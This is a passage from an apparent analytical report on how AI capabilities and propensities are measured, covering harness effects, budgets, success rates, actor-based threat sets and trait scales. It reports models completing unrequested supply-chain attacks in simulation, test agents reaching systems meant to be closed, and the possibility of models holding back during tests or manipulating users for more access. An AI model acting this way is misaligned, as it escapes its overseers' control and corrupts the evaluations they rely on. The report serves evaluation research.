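According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach High in either field even after this training. The experiment is good evidence of what attackers roughly like those assumed could do, but weaker evidence of the model's true maximum. The researchers had small training sets and simple tools, and they acknowledge that they may have fallen short of what the model could do. They also did not give rival open-weight models equivalent training, so the comparison probably understates what those models could do and overstates how much gpt-oss adds. However, Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could take open-weight models to High.

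METR (2025) reviewed the method under a non-disclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI said it had adopted nine of them. METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had published no clear criteria for High. OpenAI said it had internal thresholds but didn't share them, so outsiders can't check Clymer's last step, from the test scores to the conclusion about risk. METR also noted a case that the study's assumptions don't cover. A better-funded biology company might retrain the model heavily for its own purposes and publish the result, and an attacker could then use abilities he could never have paid for.

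### Ordinary harm and the worst case

One objection is that a maximum overstates the harm from ordinary use. The toy model from the start of this report produced 600 successful attacks in 100,000 uses. If the developer ignores propensity and assumes that every use is an attack with the same 30% chance of success, it gets 30,000, which is 50 times as many. A developer who treated that figure as a forecast would restrict many harmless users to prevent little harm.

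People who favour maximum estimates can accept this arithmetic, because they use the maximum as a bound, not a forecast. If the maximum is tolerable, the developer doesn't need to know what users want. If it isn't, safety depends on safeguards and on the model's behaviour, and the developer needs separate evidence for both. The lower estimate is also sensitive to changes in how people use the model. If a prompt that defeats refusals spreads online and attacks rise from 2% to 10% of uses, the 600 becomes 3,000, which is still well below the maximum. These are good reasons to calculate the maximum, but they don't show that a high maximum alone justifies withholding a model.

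The best experimental support for the objection comes from a randomized trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 people with little laboratory experience who had eight weeks to work through tasks modelled on producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models had their safety filters switched off. Four people with AI models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five (6.6%) with only the internet. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

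The result is less conclusive because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group with AI models did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant in the full sample. Pooling the tasks after the fact, the researchers estimated that AI models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore gives some evidence against a very large average benefit, but it doesn't establish whether there was a modest benefit or none.

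The study also concerns average novices, whereas a maximum depends on the most capable people who might misuse a model. If AI models made a decisive difference to one novice in a hundred, a group of 77 would have a 46% chance of including no such person (0.99^77). Even if it included one, one extra success would hardly change the result. Many participants may also have failed to get the most out of the models. For example, 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

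This reply is limited because OpenAI's High level for biology is about help to novices, so a trial on novices is relevant to it even if the worst case is a gifted novice with better tools. The trial also tests the extrapolation step directly. AI models had outscored experts on written biology tests, but novices who used them gained much less in the laboratory than those scores might suggest. Anyone who derives a bound on real harm from written tests has to account for that gap.

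The age of the models is a stronger reason for caution. The trial ran from June to August 2025, and participants had access to GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. By July 2026, Bengio and colleagues had reported that several developers' tests no longer ruled out a high risk of biological misuse. Failing to rule out a risk is much weaker evidence than measuring one, but a trial of older models can't rule out the risk from newer ones.

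## Defining the actions open to a model

More of the novices in the laboratory trial might have succeeded with newer models or more time. Kehm's point about circumstances also applies to AI models, since whether a model "can" do something depends on the conditions, and changing them can move a score from near the bottom of a scale to near the top.

A complete claim names the model and the task, and then gives the conditions:

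- the tools and access that the model had
- the harness around it
- the computing, money and time it could spend
- the number of attempts
- who or what picked the best attempt
- any help from people
- any further training
- which safeguards were on
- the success rate that counts as being able to do the task

The model's name also has to be exact. Carro and colleagues ask which version the testers used and whether it was the original model or a fine-tuned variant.

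### Tools, access and harness

A model's tools and access determine which actions are open to it. A model that can only write text might produce working attack software, but it couldn't attack anything without a way to run commands. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) distinguish a system's affordances from its permissions to use them. If a company connects a model to an email account, the account is an affordance, and a rule that the model may write only to colleagues is a permission. They advise considering every action that an affordance could enable, which here includes writing to strangers. A permission limits what the model can do only if something enforces it, such as a filter that blocks outside addresses. Otherwise, it limits only what an obedient model will do. In 2026, agents under test reached systems that the test designers had thought were closed to them, and OpenAI's *GPT-6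 Astra* describes a new evaluation that drew on one such incident.

The harness can change a score even when the tools stay the same. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, and its score depends on how few actions a player needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for one model under two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long sessions (compaction).

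| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The best scores are 62.7% and 99.9%, and the higher one cost less ($18,817 versus $26,098). The effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts, made a large difference under the Standard harness and almost none under the Provider Adapter. Testers therefore can't measure the effect of each condition separately and add the results.

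OpenAI reported a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra are consistent with this result.

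ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under identical, minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter harness to show how well a model does with its maker's own features. Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* recounts that many reports, including TNW's own, set Astra's 99.9% under the Provider Adapter against Sol's 7.8% under the Standard harness. This made Astra's score look almost 13 times as high as Sol's, when it is 8 times as high with both models under the Standard harness.

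### Budget, time and attempts

FrontierMath Erdős shows what extra money can buy. It consists of 68 conjectures posed or studied by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all of them open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 and the other four models solved none. The researchers then made less systematic attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different agent setups. Across all attempts it solved 5:

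| Problem | Solved in | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 attempts | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 attempts | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 attempts | $617 |

All ten solutions to problems 74 and 126 cost less than $300, and every solution to the other three cost more. If the researchers had stopped these attempts at $300, the count would have stayed at 2. The extra solved problems therefore seem to have come more from larger budgets per attempt than from extra tries. This evidence is weak because the setups varied and a model may work differently when told it has $300 rather than $1,000.

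Spending more also brought diminishing returns. The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per solved problem. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or more than $40,000 per solved problem. Of the 63 conjectures that Astra never solved, 56 had two to five completed attempts each.

Outsiders can't calculate a success rate when nobody publishes the number of attempts. Adamczewski and Bloom take up this complaint from the mathematician Terence Tao, who pointed out in a 2026 lecture that people announce AI's successes in mathematics but not its failures.

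Testers' time also limits an evaluation. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. With more time, evaluators can fix faults, rerun tests and design new ones for the specific model. A claim should therefore include how much time the testers had, as well as how much the model had.

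### Who picks the best attempt

Repeated attempts help only if somebody can tell which one worked. Most tasks have no automatic checker, but in FrontierMath Erdős a program checks every proof, so one success among many failures is enough.

Suppose a model succeeds in 30% of attempts. A user reads up to ten of them in turn and keeps the first that looks right. If *p* is the model's success rate, *a* the share of good attempts that the user accepts and *b* the share of bad attempts that the user accepts, then the attempt the user keeps is good with probability

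$$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}$$

If the user accepts 90% of good attempts and 20% of bad ones, the chance of ending up with a good attempt is 0.27 / 0.41, or about 66%. (The chance that the user rejects all ten is about half a percent.) With a perfect checker, it would be 97%. A novice who accepts bad attempts as often as good ones would have a 30% chance, however many attempts the model made.

This is one reason the same model can be more dangerous when an expert uses it. The expert may not improve any single attempt but may still get far more out of ten. For the same reason, "succeeds at least once in ten attempts" is the right measure for breaking into a network, where the attacker can see whether an attempt worked, but may be the wrong one for designing a chemical process that the user can test only once.

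### Human help, further training and safeguards

Adamczewski and Bloom allowed no human guidance during an attempt. Tao had also complained that outsiders can't tell how much mathematicians guided the AI systems behind recent announcements. A little help can make a large difference. In OpenAI's worst-case study, every model failed the simulated networks unless the researchers gave it hints. Anyone reporting a score should state whether it describes the model alone or a model and a person together. If a person helped, they should also state how skilled that person was.

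Further training needs especially clear limits because it changes the model itself. With enough data and computing power, a developer could turn a weak model into a strong one, and the result would reflect the training more than the original model. A capability claim should therefore state the amount of training, the kind of data and the skill of the people who did the training.

Outside evaluators often can't try further training at all. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of model access:

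- With black-box access, evaluators send prompts and read the outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning.
- With grey-box access, they also see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words.
- With white-box access, they see everything and can train the model further.

Evaluators with black-box access can test a model only in configurations that involve no further training, even if they want to know what a thief could do with its weights.

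Safeguards raise a similar problem, because evaluators who test the public product measure the model and its safeguards together. This is appropriate for estimating what an ordinary user could do, but not what somebody who has stolen the weights could do. Charnock and colleagues add that the product's request limits can leave evaluators with too few runs for reliable statistics. Evaluators who also test a version without safeguards should report both results, because the difference estimates how well the safeguards work against attackers as capable as the testers.

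### The success rate that counts

Saying that a model "can" do a task might mean that it succeeds once in a hundred attempts or almost every time. The choice of success rate makes a large difference to METR's time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, fits a curve to a model's success rate on tasks of different lengths, and reports the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

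METR's curve is logistic. If *t* is the human time for a task, *h* the 50% horizon and *p* the chance of success, then

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta \log_2\frac{h}{t}$$

At 80% success, the odds are 4 to 1. Going from 4 hours 49 minutes to 27 minutes halves the task length about 3.4 times, so each halving multiplies the odds of success by about 1.5. On this curve, Opus 4.5 would complete a one-hour task about 71% of the time, and its horizon at 90% success would be about 7 minutes.

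These figures are uncertain. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* gives a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The shape of the curve is also open to question. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models with a more flexible curve and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI. In that range, a small change in the success rate can change the horizon a lot. Opus 4.5's 27-minute figure is near the edge of the range and the 7-minute figure is well inside it, so the true horizon at 90% could be much shorter.

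A 50% success rate can also reflect very different patterns of success across tasks. METR found that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Extra attempts would help mainly with the last group.

The choice of tasks also affects estimates of a model's time horizon. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when METR introduced a larger set of tasks in January 2026, its estimates rose by 11% for Opus 4.5 and 55% for GPT-5, and fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4, although the models had not changed. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

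In November, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on public models' abilities relevant to speeding up AI research. The update added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of them, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff to score, and the staff considered none of them useful. A model may do well when a program checks its code and badly when an expert judges whether its work is worth having, so anyone making a claim about a model's capability also has to state what counts as success.

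Strict checking can make a model look less capable than it is. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites an earlier AI proof about distances between points. The ordinary written proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version was 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a known result that Lean's library lacked. A model could find a correct argument and still run out of money while translating it into Lean.

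### Apollo's nested sets

All these conditions together define *P*, the set of permitted configurations in the formula for capability. Sharkey and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research, a group that evaluates AI models, describe three sets that differ in the affordances they assume:

- **Contextual capabilities** are what a system could do right now with the affordances it has. Browsing the web is not among them for a system without an internet connection.
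- **Reachable capabilities** also include what it could do with affordances it could obtain from its present position. Suppose a model can't add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web. It could find an online calculator, so six-digit addition is within its reach.
- **Absolute capabilities** are what it could do given any hypothetical affordances, whether or not it could obtain them. A trained model in storage is absolutely capable of acting as a chatbot, although it can't do anything until somebody loads it onto a computer.

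Every contextual capability is also reachable, and every reachable capability is also absolute. Connecting a model to the internet expands its contextual and reachable capabilities but leaves its absolute capabilities unchanged. Absolute capabilities can grow greatly during training, while the system still has almost no way to act. For this reason, Sharkey and colleagues want auditors to review both new models and decisions that give a system more affordances.

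Reachable capabilities are often the most useful of the three for judging what a deployed system might do, but they are hard to establish. Testers have to follow a chain in which one tool leads to another, and the model may fail at any step. If it needs three steps to get a tool and each works 80% of the time, it gets the tool only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 51%). People can also be part of the chain, and Stix and colleagues want developers to consider that future systems might manipulate users into giving them more affordances.

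Before testing absolute capability, evaluators have to rule out affordances that would do the work for the model. If "any affordance" includes a team of hackers who do whatever the model asks, almost any model is capable of a serious attack. Kehm made much the same complaint about gross capability.

### What follows from the choice of set

Widening the permitted set can't lower the maximum, so a score that a model reaches in one set is a lower bound for any larger set that contains it. Astra's 62.7% is a lower bound for any set that contains both harnesses, and its 2 solved conjectures are a lower bound for what it could do with more money. Upper bounds carry over from the larger set to the smaller one, so if no configuration in the larger set can exceed 50%, none in the smaller set can either.

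The rule applies only when the old configurations remain available. Under the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning effort and 17.5% with low effort. Replacing no effort with low effort would have roughly halved the score, but allowing both would have kept the maximum at 35.2%. Similarly, forcing a model to use a new tool can make it perform worse, but making the tool optional can't lower the true maximum.

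Measured capability may still fall when the set grows, because testers who spread the same number of runs over more configurations may miss the best one. Some additions make no difference. Adamczewski and Bloom note that in an earlier benchmark of open mathematical conjectures, neither a more elaborate harness nor a library of research papers improved on a basic agent.

The choice of set has another consequence when people use configurations that the testers didn't include. Let *M* be the maximum in the tested set, *w* the share of real use outside it, *a* the average score in use inside the set and *b* the average score in use outside it. Then

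$$\text{expected behaviour} = (1-w)a + wb$$

If *b* is greater than *M*, this average exceeds the measured capability whenever

$$w > \frac{M-a}{b-a}$$

If the supposed maximum, *M*, is Astra's 62.7% under the Standard harness, and performance averages 40% inside the tested set and 97% outside it, then average performance across all use exceeds *M* once about 40% of use falls outside the set. This could easily happen, because OpenAI uses retained reasoning and compaction in ChatGPT and Codex, so ordinary users of those products doing similar tasks would already be outside the Standard harness.

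Even a small share of uses can matter when the action is harmful. Suppose testers never get a model to complete an attack while its safeguards are on, so *M* and *a* are both zero. If 1% of uses after release get around the safeguards to attempt an attack, and 30% of those attempts succeed, the average is 0.3%, or 300 successful attacks in 100,000 uses. The test result could be accurate for the configurations tested but poorly predict what happens after release.

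### Matching the set to an actor

Evaluators can choose a sensible set of actions by deciding whose actions they want to bound. The entries below are rough starting points, and a real evaluation would need figures.

| Actor | Tools, budget and attempts | Training and safeguards | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Public product, small budget, a few attempts | No further training; safeguards on, though the user may copy a known way around them | Mostly the user's own knowledge |
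| Skilled group | Custom harness, larger budget, many attempts | Fine-tuning if the weights are public; safeguards often removed or bypassed | A few specialists |
| State | Private tools, large computing resources, long campaigns | Heavy retraining, perhaps of stolen weights; no developer safeguards | Large expert teams |
| Model acting alone | Whatever the deployment provides and the model can reach; perhaps one attempt before somebody notices | Usually no further training; monitoring and access limits stay on | Only people it can persuade or deceive |

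The attacker that OpenAI assumed in its study of gpt-oss falls between the skilled group and the state. The study's results are a lower bound on what a state with more money and better researchers could do.

Each actor's set of actions includes roughly everything in the set above it in the table, except when the actor is the model alone. An agent that works inside a company may hold passwords and see internal code that no outside group could get, even though it can't retrain itself. A thorough test of what a state could do with the weights might therefore miss what the agent could do with the access it already has.

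Skilled testers can stand in for a human attacker during an evaluation. To stand in for the model itself, Redwood Research wants a substitute that behaves at least as dangerously as the real model might. Asking the model to do its best is not enough if it might hold back during the test.

Evaluating every model as if its user had a state's resources would be cautious, but it could mislead, because a state may already employ people who can do everything the model can. To estimate the risk that the model adds, evaluators have to compare what an actor could do with the model to what the same actor could do without it, given the same money and time.

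### How long a bound lasts

A bound should also state the period it covers, because users keep finding better methods. On 1 September 2026, Epoch AI reported that Astra had solved 5 of the 68 Erdős conjectures across all attempts. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 as solved, but this count includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, so it is not a score for Astra. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. A bound of 5 on what AI could prove that autumn would have been wrong within two months.

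Once people publish solutions to the benchmark's problems, later models may learn them in training, and a higher score will no longer show that a model can solve an open problem. Epoch AI therefore plans to compare models only on problems that were still unsolved when the models' training data ended.

Redwood Research proposes repeat testing, which divides a changing deployment into fixed periods and runs a new test for each one. The length of a period should depend on how quickly scores are rising and how far they are from the level that would trigger restrictions. Suppose a developer will restrict a model once attacks succeed 50% of the time. In the latest test, 30% succeeded, and better methods have been adding about 4 percentage points a month. At that rate, attacks would reach the 50% limit in five months. If a new test and any restrictions together take a month, the developer should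 start the next test within four months.

That schedule relies on steady improvement, but improvements often come in jumps. The two settings that OpenAI changed in July raised Sol's score by 25 points at once. A developer should therefore also retest whenever a major new harness or training method appears. METR's time-horizon evaluations typically take at least one to two weeks, so even a prompt retest leaves a period without up-to-date results.

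### One claim, vague and complete

The September results showed that GPT-6 Astra can solve open problems in mathematics, but a reader can't tell from that statement alone whether it solves most of them or very few, or how much help and money it needs. The conditions that Adamczewski and Bloom set for their main test provide these details.

| Condition | Complete specification |
|---|---|
| Model | Pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra |
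| Task | Prove or disprove 68 Erdős conjectures, all open in August 2026 |
| Tools and access | Command line, Lean, Python and other mathematical software; 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022; no network |
| Harness | An agent that can delegate work to copies of itself, keep notes and maintain a to-do list |
| Budget and time | $300 and 72 hours per conjecture |
| Attempts | One per conjecture |
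| Who picks and checks | A proof-checking program decides whether the submission is valid |
| Human help | None during the attempt |
| Further training | None by the testers |
| Safeguards | Unlikely to affect harmless mathematics |
| Success rate | 2 of 68 conjectures, or about 3% |
| Date of result | 1 September 2026 |

The complete claim would then read: "By 1 September 2026, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra had solved 2 of 68 selected Erdős conjectures that were open in August. It had one attempt, $300 and 72 hours for each conjecture, and used offline mathematical tools with no human help. A computer program had checked both solutions."

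Even here, the budget needed a correction. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so the researchers used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. Attempts that should have stopped at $300 ran on to between $545 and $572, and in that extra time Astra disproved a third conjecture at a cost of $405. The researchers recalculated the costs and left that solution out. With a limit of $500, the same run would have counted 3 of 68. Recalculating couldn't correct for any effect on how Astra worked. Its budget tool still showed about $140 left when it had really spent $300, and it might have worked differently with the right figure.

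## The case for estimating what a model will do

A capability claim can specify every condition under which a model could do something and still leave out how often it will do it. A model that could break into a network but never tries causes no break-ins, while a less skilled one that tries every day may cause several. On this view, evaluators should put most of their effort into estimating what a model will do in use, because harm comes from the actions it takes.

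### When every new model passes the test

A capability test can separate safe models from dangerous ones only while some models fail it. Zero Energy is AISI's hardest simulated company network, built without a planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The test therefore distinguishes Sol from its successors, but it can rank the two newer models only by cost and speed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives medians of $168 and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, and $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra.

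The two models might perform differently again on a harder network. Zero Energy had automated protection but no people watching for intruders, and a fault in its router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But if both models are already well past the skill level at which a developer takes precautions, ranking them more precisely may not change what the developer does.

Redwood Research's bound on risk, the number of attempts multiplied by the success rate, has the same problem. As the success rate approaches 100%, the bound approaches the number of attempts, and the success rate no longer reduces it. Evaluators then have to estimate the number of attempts, which depends on how users and the model behave.

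OpenAI reached this point in September, when it concluded that Astra met its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. It then said its safeguards had to protect against both malicious people using the model and the model itself taking unauthorised action. Directed tests do not measure how often the model would take unauthorised action.

### Choosing where to spend effort

A developer also can't tell from a list of possible actions which ones to guard against first. Suppose a company runs an AI agent that was able to do all three things below in tests. The rates and costs are invented.

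| Harmful action | Times per 100,000 uses | Cost each time | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes a user's files | 40 | $1,000 | $40,000 |
| Sends private data to an outsider | 5 | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| Attacks another organisation's network | 0.1 | $500,000 | $50,000 |

If the company can afford only one new monitor, and each would stop the same share of the actions it targets, the company should choose the one for private data, even though that monitor's target is neither the worst of the three actions nor the most common. Kirtland made a similar argument about commanders with too few troops to defend everywhere.

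The choice is sensitive to how often the rarest action happens. If network attacks happen 0.3 times in 100,000 uses instead of 0.1, their expected cost rises to $150,000 and they become the priority. The company therefore needs to know the rate of a very rare event to within a factor of about two, which is hard to achieve with any test.

### What a propensity evaluation compares

A capability evaluation sorts attempts into successes and failures. A propensity evaluation sorts them by something other than skill, such as whether an agent stayed within its instructions, and counts how often the model acts each way. Testers usually need the full record of what the agent did, because two agents can return the same correct answer even if only one broke a rule to get it. They also have to decide which behaviour is better, which is less obvious than what counts as success. For example, an agent that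 asks permission before every step will break few rules but may be useless.

On 28 September 2026, AISI published an evaluation of this kind. It measured how often OpenAI's models carried out supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, when nobody had asked for one. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives these rates:

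| Model | Runs with a completed out-of-scope attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (pre-release) | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | none |

The runs took place in a simulation, so the models touched no live systems. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity. When a model asked for permission, it got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. AISI also tried instructions that limited the scope to the listed, local parts of the environment, and Astra still occasionally completed attacks.

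Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and the two older models never did. Testers who counted how often a model asks first would have ranked Astra above Sol from the same runs. Some of the gap in completed attacks may also come from Astra's greater skill, since the count leaves out failed attempts.

OpenAI reported that in its own evaluations Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in one set of 54,218 simulated tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. If Sol faced the same number of tasks, the rates were about 6 per 10,000 tasks for Astra and 13 for Sol.

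Both results can be right, because the tests put the models in different situations. Suppose that model A misbehaves in 30% of hard situations, in which breaking a rule is the easiest way to finish the task, and in 0.05% of ordinary ones. Model B misbehaves in 6% of hard situations and 0.15% of ordinary ones. If *w* is the share of hard situations in real use, the overall rates are

$$\text{A: } 0.30w + 0.0005(1-w) \qquad \text{B: } 0.06w + 0.0015(1-w)$$

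A and B misbehave equally often when *w* is about 0.4%. If hard situations make up 0.1% of use, A misbehaves about half as often as B, and at 1%, about 1.7 times as often. A developer who doesn't know *w* can't tell which model will behave better, even with perfect measurements in both kinds of situation.

### A measure that takes account of the question

A rate such as 29.2% belongs to one set of situations. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues try to measure a tendency in a way that carries over to other sets, by describing both the model and each question on the same scale. They start from a standard method for measuring ability in people. If θ is a person's ability, *b* the difficulty of a question and *a* a slope, then the chance of a correct answer is

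$$P = \sigma(a(\theta - b)), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

This is the logistic curve. The chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty, and it rises towards 100% as ability increases. A larger slope makes the rise steeper. The curve never falls, so it can't describe a trait such as caution, which a model can have too much of.

For such traits, each question gets a lower limit *b<sub>l</sub>* and an upper limit *b<sub>u</sub>*, and θ becomes the model's level of the trait. The range between the limits is the question's "ideal band". One logistic curve rises at the lower limit, another falls at the upper limit, and Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply the two:

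$$P = A\,\sigma(a'(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a'(b_u - \theta))$$

Multiplying two ordinary logistic curves with slope *a* causes a problem, because the peak falls below 100%, and it falls further as the band gets narrower. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues explain why this is wrong with a choice between two pots of money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does. But a model with no preference should get both questions right. They therefore make the slope steeper for narrow bands and scale up the result. With *r* as half the width of the band,

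$$a' = a + e^{1/r} - 1, \qquad A = \frac{1}{\sigma(a'r)^2}$$

The chance of success is now exactly 1 in the middle of the band and close to 0.5 at its limits. With a base slope of 1, the chance at the limits is between 0.50 and 0.57 for any band width.

Their example is the choice described earlier between a guaranteed $10 and gambles on $30 or $500. They give this question limits of −3 and 1 on a scale where higher numbers mean more caution. The band is 4 wide, so *r* = 2. If the base slope is 1, then *a′* = e<sup>0.5</sup> ≈ 1.65 and *A* ≈ 1.075.

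| Model's level of caution | Rising curve | Falling curve | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.964 | 0.964 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.500 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 1.000 | 0.036 | 0.04 |

A model at level 3 nearly always takes the safe $10, so it nearly always gets the question wrong. The formula is less convincing at level 0, where it gives a 90% chance of success. A risk-neutral chooser should take the $30 gamble every time, since it is worth the most on average, but the curve peaks in the middle of the band, which here is −1.

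The same formula can describe both skills and tendencies, because the ability curve is a special case of it. If a question has no upper limit, because too much of the trait never hurts, then *b<sub>u</sub>* goes to infinity and the falling curve equals 1 everywhere. The adjusted slope returns to *a* and the scaling factor to 1, leaving only the original logistic curve.

The researchers estimate a model's trait level by finding the value of θ that makes its actual answers most probable (maximum likelihood). Suppose a model answers the gambling question correctly but fails another with limits of −1 and 3. If its level were 0, it would have a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, so this combination of results would have a probability of 0.90 × 0.10, or about 9%. At −2, it would have a 90% chance on the gambling question but only 17% on the other, so the combination would have a probability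 of about 74%. So −2 is a much better estimate. With more questions, a computer searches for the best value. In a simulation of 1,000 questions with a true level of −1.5, this method gave −1.51, while a simpler one based on averaging the results gave −1.09.

### Four traits and what they predict

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested the method on twelve language models and four traits: preference for red over blue, caution about risk, sociability, and "ultracrepidarianism", the habit of answering questions one doesn't know enough about. They wrote about 350 multiple-choice questions for each trait and kept them easy, so that wrong answers would come from bias rather than a lack of skill. In one question, a researcher chooses between a guaranteed $500, a guaranteed $400, and a 75.2% chance of $515. The guaranteed $500 is the best option, and only a model with a strong preference for risk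 would choose the gamble. Another language model, GPT-4.1, read the questions and set the limits for each one.

As a check, the researchers gave the models standing instructions that pushed them towards seven levels of each trait, from −3 to +3. The measured and instructed levels had a correlation of at least 0.9 in 37 of 48 combinations of model and trait, and most of the exceptions involved sociability. This shows that the scale responds to deliberate changes, but the test is modest because the instructions told the models to answer in the way that the questions measured.

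The results without any bias instruction are harder to interpret. Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, scored −2.79 for caution with no standing instruction, which is close to reckless. When instructed to have no systematic preference, it scored 1.33, though the curve fitted those answers poorly. If a neutral instruction can change a model's score that much, the trait level applies to a particular configuration of the model, just as a capability score does.

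The researchers then asked whether knowing about tendencies helps predict success on other tasks. They trained a program to predict which of 360 reading questions a model would get right. Half of the questions had no answer in the text, so a model that always gives an answer would do badly on them. One version of the program used only what each question demanded in 18 kinds of skill and knowledge. Another also used each question's limits for ultracrepidarianism. They scored the predictions by the chance that the program rates a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

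Averaging the published results for nine models at three levels of bias gives 0.667 with skills alone and 0.683 with ultracrepidarianism added. Adding the other three traits made no further difference on average. On six existing benchmarks that nobody had designed to test tendencies, the gain depended on whether the program had already seen questions from the same benchmark:

| Test | Average gain | Models that improved | *p*-value |
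|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar benchmarks | 0.0015 | 8 of 12 | 0.38 |
| Questions from a benchmark left out of training | 0.0190 | 10 of 12 | 0.0068 |

The gain on unfamiliar benchmarks matters more, since a developer wants to predict behaviour in situations it hasn't tested, but it is small. Given 100 pairs, each with one success and one failure, the program would put about two more pairs in the right order. The twelve models answered the same six benchmarks, so their results are not independent, and the *p*-value probably overstates the strength of the evidence. The program also received the limits of each question but not the model's measured trait level. The experiment therefore supports describing tasks by the tendencies they call for, but it doesn't directly show that a trait level measured on one set of questions predicts behaviour on another.

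### Twenty-eight traits

A preference for red over blue is useful for testing a method, but it will not lead a developer to delay a release. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* offers 8,376 questions on 28 traits, grouped into survival, needs, personality, influence and values. The traits include the need for power, cooperativeness and Machiavellianism, which are closer to what concerns people who assess dangerous models. All 28 use the scale from −3 to +3. The questions for each trait are set in ten high-risk contexts, such as financial advice and cybersecurity. Researchers can also use the scoring guides to label existing benchmarks, so different groups no longer need to invent their own scales.

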